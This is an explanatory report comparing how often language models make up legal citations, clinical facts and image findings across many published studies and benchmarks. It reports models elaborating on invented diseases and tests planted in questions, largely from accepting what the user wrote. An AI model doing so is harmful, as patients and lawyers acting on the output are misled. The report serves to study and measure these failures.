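Liu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which resembled how lawyers and people without lawyers use ChatGPT. They wrote 92 prompts asking for legal documents similar to ones in which courts had found invented citations. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each the default for free users in its day. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked them all up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

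A citation counted as a hallucination if no such case existed, or if the name and the volume and page numbers belonged to different cases. One model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", for example. There is a case at that place in the volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

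Newer models also put more citations into each document and chose less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times in other decisions, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. The choice of obscure cases does not seem to explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates. GPT-3.5 invented the most, even though it cited the most famous cases.

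These percentages are per citation, so the share of documents with an error is higher. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. For a document of that average length, if errors fall independently, a rate of 1.23% per citation means about 13% of documents contain at least one hallucination, and 6.57% means about 53% do. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but GPT-5.1 writes more citations than average, which would raise its figure.

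The count is a lower bound on legal errors because Liu and colleagues checked only whether each case was real and correctly identified. They did not check whether the cases supported the claims they were cited for, or whether quotations attributed to real opinions were invented.

### Why the two tests give such different rates

GPT-4's rate of 58% in the first test is about 47 times GPT-4o's lowest rate in the second, and nearly nine times GPT-5.1's. Better models account for part of that gap. GPT-3.5 was included in both tests, though perhaps not in the same release, and its rate was 69% in the first and about 25% in the second. With roughly the same model, then, the rates differ by a factor of just under three.

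Much of the remaining gap probably depends on whether the researcher or the model chooses the case. Suppose a model has learned 5,000 cases well and nothing about another 95,000. If a researcher picks cases at random and the model always answers, it will be wrong about 95% of the time. If the same model drafts a brief, it can cite only the 5,000 cases it has learned and make no errors. Real models don't keep entirely to cases they have learned, as GPT-3.5's 25% shows, but they do favour familiar ones. In Dahl and colleagues' test, error rates for three of the four models dropped sharply among the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, which a model is likely to cite unprompted.

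The tests also differ in that the drafting experiment checks whether a case is real and correctly identified, while most of Dahl and colleagues' questions are about the case's contents. Their closest equivalent to the drafting experiment is a request for the citation of a named case. GPT-3.5, with sample answers in the prompt, got the citation wrong for 64% of Supreme Court cases and more than 90% of lower-court cases. Asking for less is therefore not the only reason the drafting test is easier.

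The drafting rate is the better guide for someone who asks a chatbot to write a motion. The rate from Dahl and colleagues fits better when the chatbot doesn't choose the cases, as when someone asks about the cases in the other side's brief, or a tenant without a lawyer asks about a ruling by the local district court.

GPT-5.1 is the newest model in either test. The best scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply since late 2025, so current models would probably do much better on random cases too. It is hard to guess from a general score how much better they would do on an obscure trial ruling.

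### Statutes and precedents in Japan

Error rates are not always low when a model chooses which legal authorities to cite. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o (November 2024 release), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (April 2025) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) write essays for Japan's bar exam. Each model answered 21 questions under three conditions: with the question alone, with sample essays added, and with both sample essays and the relevant statutes. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 essays.

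Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false. Of 2,575 mentions of statutes, 381 (14.8%) were false. These totals include essays for which the prompt supplied the statutes. In those essays, 15.0% of all mentions were false, compared with 26.5% in the closed-book essays.

The rate for precedents is far above any rate in the American drafting experiment. The checking was somewhat stricter, since a real precedent with a misquoted passage counted as false. A model also has less choice of precedents in the examination, because only some bear on the issues each question raises. Japanese court decisions may be scarcer in training data too, though the study does not test this.

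The totals mostly describe o3, which made 60% of the mentions and 80% of the false ones. When the models had only the question, they differed widely in how much they cited:

| Model | Mentions per essay | False mentions | False mentions per essay | Average mark out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.4 | 34.7% | 11.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.9 | 14.6% | 1.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 11.7% | 0.6 | 16.2 |

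Law faculty at a Japanese university marked each essay on how well it identified the issues and applied the law. They gave o3 the highest average of the three, even though its essays contained about 11 false references each.

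## How often do models make things up in medical answers and clinical notes?

Published hallucination rates in medicine run from about 1% to more than 80%. The lowest come mainly from tests of note-writing, and the highest from tests that use medical images or plant a falsehood in the question. Differences between models explain only part of this range, since GPT-5's published rate is 1.6% on one medical test and 65% on another.

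### Notes of consultations

AI scribes turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 (the June 2023 release) on this task, using 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

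A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. The doctors called either kind of error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations, and 84 of those were major. The notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%) of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of those omissions were major.

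The 1.47% is a rate per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. The true share is probably lower because the errors clustered. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. A prompt that included a detailed style guide and let the model write "unknown" produced one major hallucination in 25 notes.

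About 30% of the hallucinations were negations, which contradicted something in the consultation. A note might record that a patient has no allergies when the patient had just named one. Asgari and colleagues consider these the most worrying kind, because someone who reads only the note can't tell which version is true.

The researchers work for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe, and took their starting prompts from its product. They conclude that notes generated with their best prompts had fewer errors than notes written by people, citing an earlier study that found about one error and four omissions per human-written note. Different people marked the two sets of notes, so the comparison is loose.

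*Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for nursing notes at a hospital in Taiwan. Nurses dictated their observations, and GPT-4o arranged the transcripts into a standard format. Across 327 samples, an average of 2.51% of the claims in a note had no support in the transcript. GPT-4o also checked the notes for unsupported claims, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

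Other studies of medical summaries have found far more hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%. The widely quoted figure from Asgari and colleagues is the lowest in that range, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

### Cases with an invented detail

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested models with false-premise questions. They wrote 300 patient cases, which doctors checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

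HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* lists some of the made-up terms, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot described the nonexistent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), reports rates of 50% to 82% for six models. The researchers then tried two remedies. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers less random, had no significant effect. A warning in the prompt, only one line long, cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. (The preprint's summary says that the range of 50% to 82% covers all the prompts, but it can't include the results with the warning, since GPT-4o's rate was then only 23%.)

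The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). The GPT-5 figures below come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of that work.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

The one-line general warning can't have taught GPT-4o that serum neurostatin doesn't exist, yet the model's error rate fell by 30 percentage points. More than half of its errors on this test must therefore have come from accepting what the user wrote, not from being unable to recognise that the term was invented.

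GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the one-line warning in the prompt and much better with it. A hospital using this test to choose between them would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether the prompt included the warning.

The warning may also lead a model to question real but unusual tests, which would be a serious fault in a tool for specialists. This design could not detect that problem, because every case contained an invented detail and the researchers scored only the model's response to it.

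These rates apply only when the question contains a falsehood. Doctors don't usually ask about imaginary diseases, but they do mistype drug names and copy errors from old notes. If 1% of a hospital's queries contained such a mistake, a model that accepted 53% of the mistakes would give about one bad answer in 200 queries as a result.

### Treatment recommendations

In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025) tested five AI systems on 50 clinical scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose treatment changes quickly as new drugs arrive. Three of the systems were general models. The others were Myelo, a chatbot that retrieves information about the disease, and HopeAI, which gathers and analyses evidence from clinical trials in several steps. Three specialists rated every answer without knowing which system had produced it. To measure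 hallucination, they recorded whether each answer contained fabricated information.

| System | Hallucinated | Completely accurate | Ready for clinical use without editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 3.3% | 64.7% | 6.0% |
| HopeAI | 5.3% | 82.0% | 25.3% |
| Myelo | 5.3% | 58.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 50.0% | 2.7% |

The hallucination rates are low partly because hallucination is defined narrowly. The specialists found fabrication in 10% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but they rated only half of its answers completely accurate. Advice can be out of date, incomplete or wrong for the patient without containing anything invented. The system with the fewest hallucinations, o1-preview, was much less useful than HopeAI, though some of the authors work for HopeAI.

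The specialists seldom agreed on which answers contained a hallucination. The published rates average their votes, and the paper also reports how often the votes were split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10% represents 15 of 150 votes, and the specialists disagreed about exactly 15 of its answers, so only one specialist flagged each of those answers. By the same arithmetic, at least one specialist flagged 45 of the 250 answers from all five systems (18%), at least two flagged only three answers (1.2%), and no answer was flagged by all three. Zhai and colleagues describe agreement as high, which is true mainly because the specialists agreed that most answers contained no fabrication.

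The paper is also inconsistent about what it tested. It dates all the answers to June 2024 but gives September 2024 as the release date of o1-preview. It says in one place that the general models relied only on internal knowledge and in another that they could search the web, so it is unclear whether their results belong with closed-book or open-book tests.

### Medical images

Outside trick questions, the highest rates come from tests in which a model interprets a scan. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 180 images from a German hospital, divided equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each system interpreted every image twice between December 2024 and March 2025, once with only the image and a request for the most likely diagnosis, and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint as well. When given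 the patient's details, the systems also had to name the finding that supported the diagnosis.

Two radiologists looked for findings that were not in the image and for mistakes about the type of scan or body part. They found hallucinations in 1,875 of 2,520 assessments, or 74.4%. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest rate, 51.7%, and Perplexity AI the highest, 82.8%. Almost all the hallucinations were invented findings. The systems gave the right diagnosis 17.3% of the time.

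Giving the systems information about the patient raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0% and cut the share of assessments with invented findings from 81.4% to 67.4%. The researchers suspect that the systems relied more on the text than on the image, since many explanations cited the patient's symptoms without mentioning anything visible in the scan.

The systems had little room to abstain, because if one declined to give medical advice, the researchers told it that the request was for research and asked it to answer directly. Each system also saw only one image, whereas a radiologist would normally look through a whole series. However, two radiologists had picked the image that showed the problem most clearly, which should have made the task easier.

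LLaVA-Med, a model built for biomedical use, was correct in 10.6% of assessments, well behind the best general models. The review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* cites a broader comparison by Kim et al. in which a general model also beat a medical one.

Hallucination rates also depend on the type of image and how answers are marked. In an earlier study of 230 scans, about a third of them ultrasound, GPT-4V had a hallucination rate of 46.8%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*. Every system in the German study had a higher rate, although most of them are newer than GPT-4V.

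Newer models do much better on radiology examinations. Von der Stück and colleagues cite an examination on which a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0%, while the average human candidate scored 72.9%. Their own results suggest that such scores may not predict how well a model does in hospital work, because an examination question is far more structured than a request to interpret a scan.

### Open health questions

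OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, also built HealthBench, a test that uses 5,000 health scenarios validated by medical professionals. On health questions, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 15.8%, while GPT-5's rate was 1.6% when it reasoned before answering, according to ICT&Health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?*.

Without the warning, GPT-5's rate on Omar and colleagues' cases was about 40 times as high. Both results can be right, because most health questions, unlike these cases, contain no planted falsehood.

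*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos et al. that measured the safety of answers to 222 patient questions. In that study, 5% to 13% of answers from Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were unsafe. These are not hallucination rates, because an answer can be unsafe without containing a hallucination, and many hallucinations are harmless.

### How many hallucinations could change treatment

Studies of hallucination rarely measure the possible harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

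Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, sorted hallucinations by what might happen if a clinician acted on them. In May and June 2026, they put 100 orthodontics questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which had access to search. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent type of brace. An answer could fall into more than one of the categories below.

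| Possible consequence | Example | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a treatment decision | Describing a treatment protocol that does not exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Wastes time or money | Giving specifications for a nonexistent appliance | 98 (19.6%) |
| Makes the answer harder to check | Citing a paper that the databases do not contain | 420 (84.0%) |
| Any hallucination | | 449 (89.8%) |

Hallucinations were about seven times as common as errors that could change treatment. Most of the difference came from citations. The overall hallucination rate included 78 answers counted only because a failed database request prevented the researchers from checking a citation. Without those answers, the rate falls to 74.2%.

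The models' ranking also depended on their citations. Overall hallucination rates ran from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 gave nearly 11 citations per answer, and the databases had no record of about half of them. Claude gave three per answer, and about a sixth were missing from the databases. Rates of errors that could change treatment varied much less, from 10% to 16%.

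The narrower gap is weak evidence that the models are similarly safe. Gaps measured in percentage points tend to shrink when all the rates fall. In relative terms, the worst model had 1.4 times as many hallucinations as the best, but 1.6 times as many errors that could change treatment. No two models differed significantly on these errors, but the study was too small to settle the question. Allaf and Ozcan calculate that it had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference.

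The 13% depends heavily on the choice of questions. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented detail, but in only 1.8% of answers to the others. The 1.8% may be too low, because the scoring rules did not count protocols that a model made up when the question contained no invented detail.

Allaf and Ozcan created the severity categories themselves and decided after their main analysis to use them. When they tried other reasonable definitions of a clinically important error, hallucinations were 2.1 to 7.9 times as common as such errors.

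The share of hallucinations that could affect care varies between studies, so a hallucination rate can't be converted into a rate of dangerous errors by a fixed factor. In the orthodontic study, about 14% of the answers with a hallucination contained an error that could change treatment. In Asgari and colleagues' consultation notes, which had a far lower hallucination rate, doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinated sentences could affect diagnosis or treatment.

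### Errors of omission

Most hallucination tests, including Vectara's, don't count omissions, but Asgari and colleagues counted them. Although hallucinations were more likely to be major, omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%).

Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of treatment for acute stroke. A single model had a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A system that divided the work among several agents lowered these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%.

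*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026, provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers based 100 cases on written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, they listed about 40 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). A system made an error of commission if it recommended an action rated 3 or below, and an error of omission if it left out one rated 7 or above. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

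Researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The systems gave advice that could have caused severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, with the lowest rates among the four clinical tools. Across all the systems, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Even the remaining errors were not necessarily hallucinations. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. The study presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but Gemini misjudged the risk rather than inventing a fact.

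Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look. A judge model compared each answer with the list, and the researchers say it was very strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The severe-harm rates therefore describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as a complete plan.

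The study also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing. Such an adviser would get a perfect score on a hallucination test, but the study found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any model tested.

Doctors also leave things out. In a randomised trial within the study, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases and could use GPT-5.4 for some of those cases. Their plans scored higher when they had access to it, but still lower than the plans many AI systems produced alone. In the chat records, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors then left out of their plans.

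## Do error rates still rise in medicine and law when the test is held constant?

GPT-4 gave false answers to 58% of questions about random court cases, and GPT-5 had errors in 1.4% of its summaries on Vectara's first dataset. The two figures differ in model, task, scoring and subject, so the gap is little evidence of how law affects error rates. Measuring the effect of the subject requires testing the same models with the same procedure in several fields. Vectara's newer dataset, HalluHard and AA-Omniscience all do this to some degree. HalluHard's results are the most informative, and they don't show a general rise in errors in professional fields. Without web search, models made about as many errors in medicine as on questions about research papers, and far fewer in law.

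### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the test Magesh and colleagues built for legal research tools, without its false-premise questions. A language model wrote another 50 from past California bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from guidelines available before 2023, including those of NICE, the body that issues treatment guidance in England. The model also wrote the research questions, using abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had 5 to 30.

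Each opening question begins a three-turn conversation. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one after each of the tested model's first two answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

In law, medicine and research, the test grades individual claims. Software extracts the claims that cite a source and randomly samples five from each answer. For each claim, it searches the web in up to five rounds, opens the full text of promising pages and PDFs, and passes about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages to a judge model. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist, a detail of the citation is wrong, or the text doesn't fully support the claim. The test ignores claims without a citation and doesn't count abstentions as errors.

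These rules are so strict that the judge rejected one reference to a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. A failed claim may therefore be true. A medical error rate of 85% means that a reader who followed the citations would usually find something wrong with the source or its support for the claim, not that 85% of the medical statements are false.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages or functions that don't exist. One invented function fails the entire answer. The programming rates are therefore not comparable with those for the other three fields, and neither is the paper's headline figure for each model, which averages all four fields.

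To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used claim-level marking on only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three fields. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

### Error rates by field

The table shows seven of the 15 model configurations that the researchers tested without search, and the two that they also tested with it.

| Model | Released | Law | Medicine | Research papers | Programming (per answer) |
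|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Dec 2025 | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | Dec 2025 | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | Nov 2025 | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% |
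| DeepSeek-Reasoner (V3.2) | Dec 2025 | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | Nov 2025 | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| Average of all 15 without search | | 55.5% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 50.3% |

All 15 models had a lower error rate in law than in medicine or research. The average error rates in medicine and research differed by less than half a point.

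The 41-point gap between law and medicine is too large to be a sampling accident. If claims failed independently of one another, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate in law would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. If the claims in each conversation were either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 10 points.

HalluHard uses the same procedure in every field, but that doesn't make the questions equally hard, and differences in error rates may come more from the questions than from the subjects. One legal question describes a mechanic on trial for assault who told a witness, the night before the crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and asks whether the witness can testify to this. The answer depends on a rule that American evidence courses routinely cover, and the model can choose which authorities to cite for it. One of the medical questions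 asks for the role of a class of cancer drugs "according to authoritative guidelines", which pushes the model towards particular documents whose exact contents it may not have memorized.

Errors by the judge could also distort the results. Two postgraduates checked about 120 claims in ten research answers, and their agreed verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched the judge's 87.9% of the time. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. One person also reviewed 100 legal claims and agreed with the judge on 94% of the references and 86% of the content. If every legal disagreement were an error that the judge had missed, and no claim had both kinds of disagreement, Claude Opus 4.5's legal rate would rise by 20 points to about 65%, still well below its medical rate.

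Fan and colleagues report no human check of the medical claims. Guidelines can be very long, so a judge given about 1,500 words could miss a supporting passage and wrongly reject a sound claim. The medical rates are therefore the least certain of the three.

The choice of test affects error rates much more than the choice of field. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can reach an error rate of around 1% without browsing on LongFact, which tests long answers on widely documented topics. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking's error rate without search ranges from 46.9% in law to 87.3% on research papers. That is less than a twofold difference between fields, compared with a more than 40-fold difference between the two tests.

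Smaller choices within HalluHard also shift the results. Error rates in law, medicine and research rise over the three turns, partly because models repeat their own mistakes. On research questions, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back later, depending on the model. A test with a single turn would probably have reported lower rates. (In programming the rates fell, because users' follow-up questions tend to be narrower than "build this".)

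The reasoning setting affected GPT-5.2's legal error rate far more than Claude Opus 4.5's. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Changing only the reasoning setting could move GPT-5.2's legal rate by 21 points, about half the gap between law and medicine.

### What changed when models could search

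Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate by 56 points in medicine and 54 points on research papers, but by only 12 points in law. Law went from its best field of the three to its worst, though by a margin small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2-thinking also improved in medicine and research but not in law, where its error rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise is too small to count as harm, since another model, GLM-4.7, had legal error rates ranging from 64.6% to 69.4% when only its temperature setting changed.

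For Claude Opus 4.5, the large difference between medicine and law almost disappeared once the model could look things up. This suggests that it made more errors in medicine because the questions required sources it recalled poorly, not because medicine is inherently more error-prone.

Fan and colleagues don't explain why search helped so little in law. Perhaps the models were already citing familiar cases and statutes, so search had fewer invented references to remove. This is a guess, because they break errors down by type only for research questions.

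The breakdown for research questions shows how two models with the same tool can have very different error rates. Under the judge's rules, a claim with a bad reference also fails on content, so subtracting the reference failures from the content failures gives the number of misgrounded claims.

| Model, on research questions | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% |
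| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It halved the misgrounded claims for Claude Opus 4.5 but left them unchanged for GPT-5.2-thinking, so all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement came from citing real papers correctly. Fan and colleagues point to the models' choice of sources as a possible explanation. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages. Part of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read and summarise.

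### Rare facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the field itself affects how often models make things up. They wrote 350 short questions in five fields: arts, geography, history, science and research papers. In arts and research, 50 questions were about something real but obscure, such as a work by a little-known artist or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Another 50 used the same wording but were about a work or paper that did not exist. One question asked for the DOI, a permanent identification code, of a real paper on blood plasma donors with six citations.

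How often models hallucinated depended on how rare the item was, while the field seemed to make no difference. Models often guessed when the item was real but obscure, and were more likely to abstain when it was invented. The wording was the same, so it can't account for the difference.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about medicine and law, since neither was among its five fields. Each group also had only 50 questions, which gives a measured rate of 50% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between fields.

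The models were cautious about invented items here, whereas six models in the study by Omar and colleagues elaborated on invented medical details in 50% to 82% of cases. In that study, the invented test or disease was one detail in an otherwise realistic patient case. Here the question was about the invented item itself, which makes a model more likely to detect that the item is unfamiliar.

HalluHard's programming questions also vary familiarity within a single field, since Python is much more widely used than Elixir or Scala. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 28.7% of its Python answers, 62.0% of its Elixir answers and 63.3% of its Scala answers. The gap was much narrower for Claude Opus 4.5, whose rates were 20.0% for Python, 23.3% for Elixir and 29.3% for Scala. Python had the lowest error rate, or tied for it, in 16 of the 17 configurations.

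### Results by field on Vectara and AA-Omniscience

Vectara's newer dataset covers ten categories, including medicine, law, sport, politics and finance. Vectara uses the same prompt, detector and scoring rule for all of them. It reports that average hallucination rates differ consistently between categories, but doesn't single out medicine or law as unusually hard in its discussion.

Rates also rise with the complexity and length of the text, but Vectara reports results by category, complexity and length separately. If its legal texts tend to be longer than its sports reports, length alone could explain a higher rate for law. To isolate the effect of subject, Vectara would have to compare legal and sports texts of similar length and complexity.

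AA-Omniscience also uses one procedure for all its fields. Jackson and colleagues found that, at the benchmark's launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index score in law, in software engineering and in the humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 led in business. A model's rank could also differ a good deal between fields. For example, Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

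These results show which model did best in each field, but not which field was hardest. Jackson and colleagues colour the scores in each field from green for the best model to red for the worst, so a best score of 20 in health and a best score of −10 in law would be the same green. Their leaderboard still scaled field scores this way in September 2026. They also released 600 questions, but these can't show which field was hardest either, because they warn that the set is too small for reliable results by field.

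The legal questions also follow a slightly different rule. In most fields, question writers had to avoid anything that depended on knowing a particular source. Jackson and colleagues made an exception for fields such as law, where knowing a specific section of a statute is part of knowing the subject. The marking instructions include a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case, a detail few lawyers would know or need to know.

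### Why questions chosen for difficulty hide differences between fields

Even a full set of unscaled AA-Omniscience scores would not show how often models err on ordinary legal or medical questions, since Jackson and colleagues, like the SimpleQA team, chose questions partly for being hard for existing models.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions in each of two fields, and a model gets 50 wrong in the first field and 300 wrong in the second. Its error rates are 5% and 30%. To make the test harder, the tester keeps only 50 questions that the model got wrong and 50 that it got right in each field. The model's error rate on the remaining questions is 50% in both fields, so the test no longer shows the sixfold difference between them.

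Selection can also create a difference between fields where none existed. The model might err on 5% of the questions in both fields. If the tester then kept 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones from one field, but 50 wrong and 200 right from the other, the published error rates would be 50% and 20%, and the gap would come entirely from the selection.

Testers filter questions with one group of models and then test others. A new model may correctly answer questions that the earlier ones got wrong, so the bias from filtering is less uniform in practice, but it doesn't go away. A filtered test can still show whether one model knows more than another, or whether models improve from year to year, but not how often a lawyer or doctor would encounter an error in a normal week.

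HalluHard does not filter questions by the models' results, but it deliberately covers fields where obscure information is common, so its error rates also describe demanding questions.

### How the mix of questions creates a gap

A gap between fields can arise even when a model is equally reliable in all of them. Suppose a model errs on 2% of questions about common facts and 40% of questions about rare ones, whatever the subject. If *r* is the share of rare facts in a test, its overall error rate is:

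error rate = (1 − *r*) × 2% + *r* × 40%

The model's error rate is 3.9% on a general test in which 5% of the questions concern rare facts, and 24.8% on a legal test in which 60% do. The legal rate is more than six times the general one, even though the model is no worse at law than at anything else.

| Share of rare facts | Errors from common facts | Errors from rare facts | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
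| 5% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

Real tests differ at least this much. Dahl and colleagues randomly drew thousands of federal trial court cases, most of which few people ever cite, while LongFact's questions are about well-documented topics.

A tester can publish separate error rates for common and rare facts in each field. If these rates match between fields, the whole gap in overall error rates comes from the mix of common and rare facts. If a model errs on 2% of common general facts but 10% of common legal facts, something about law is raising the error rate. A law firm could then weight the rates for common and rare legal facts by how often its own lawyers ask about each.

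HalluHard could support part of such a comparison because its research questions are split evenly between famous and obscure papers, but the published results combine the two halves. Its legal and medical questions have no similar split, so nobody can tell how much of the 41-point gap between law and medicine reflects rarer facts in the medical set.

### Do the tests rank models in the same order?

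When the test method stays the same, models rank in nearly the same order in law and medicine. Among HalluHard's 15 configurations without search, the same five have the lowest error rates in both fields, though in a different order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is sixth in both. The rank correlation between the two fields is about 0.88, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

Changing the method can reverse the ranking. The table compares three of the models with published figures on both HalluHard and AA-Omniscience. Two of the three also appear in Vectara's discussion of its new dataset. All the figures date from late 2025 or early 2026, and none of the models had access to search.

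| Model | AA-Omniscience, right | AA-Omniscience, wrong | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | HalluHard, law | HalluHard, medicine | Vectara, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 67.1% | 95.7% | – |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% | 46.9% | 83.8% | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 13.6% |

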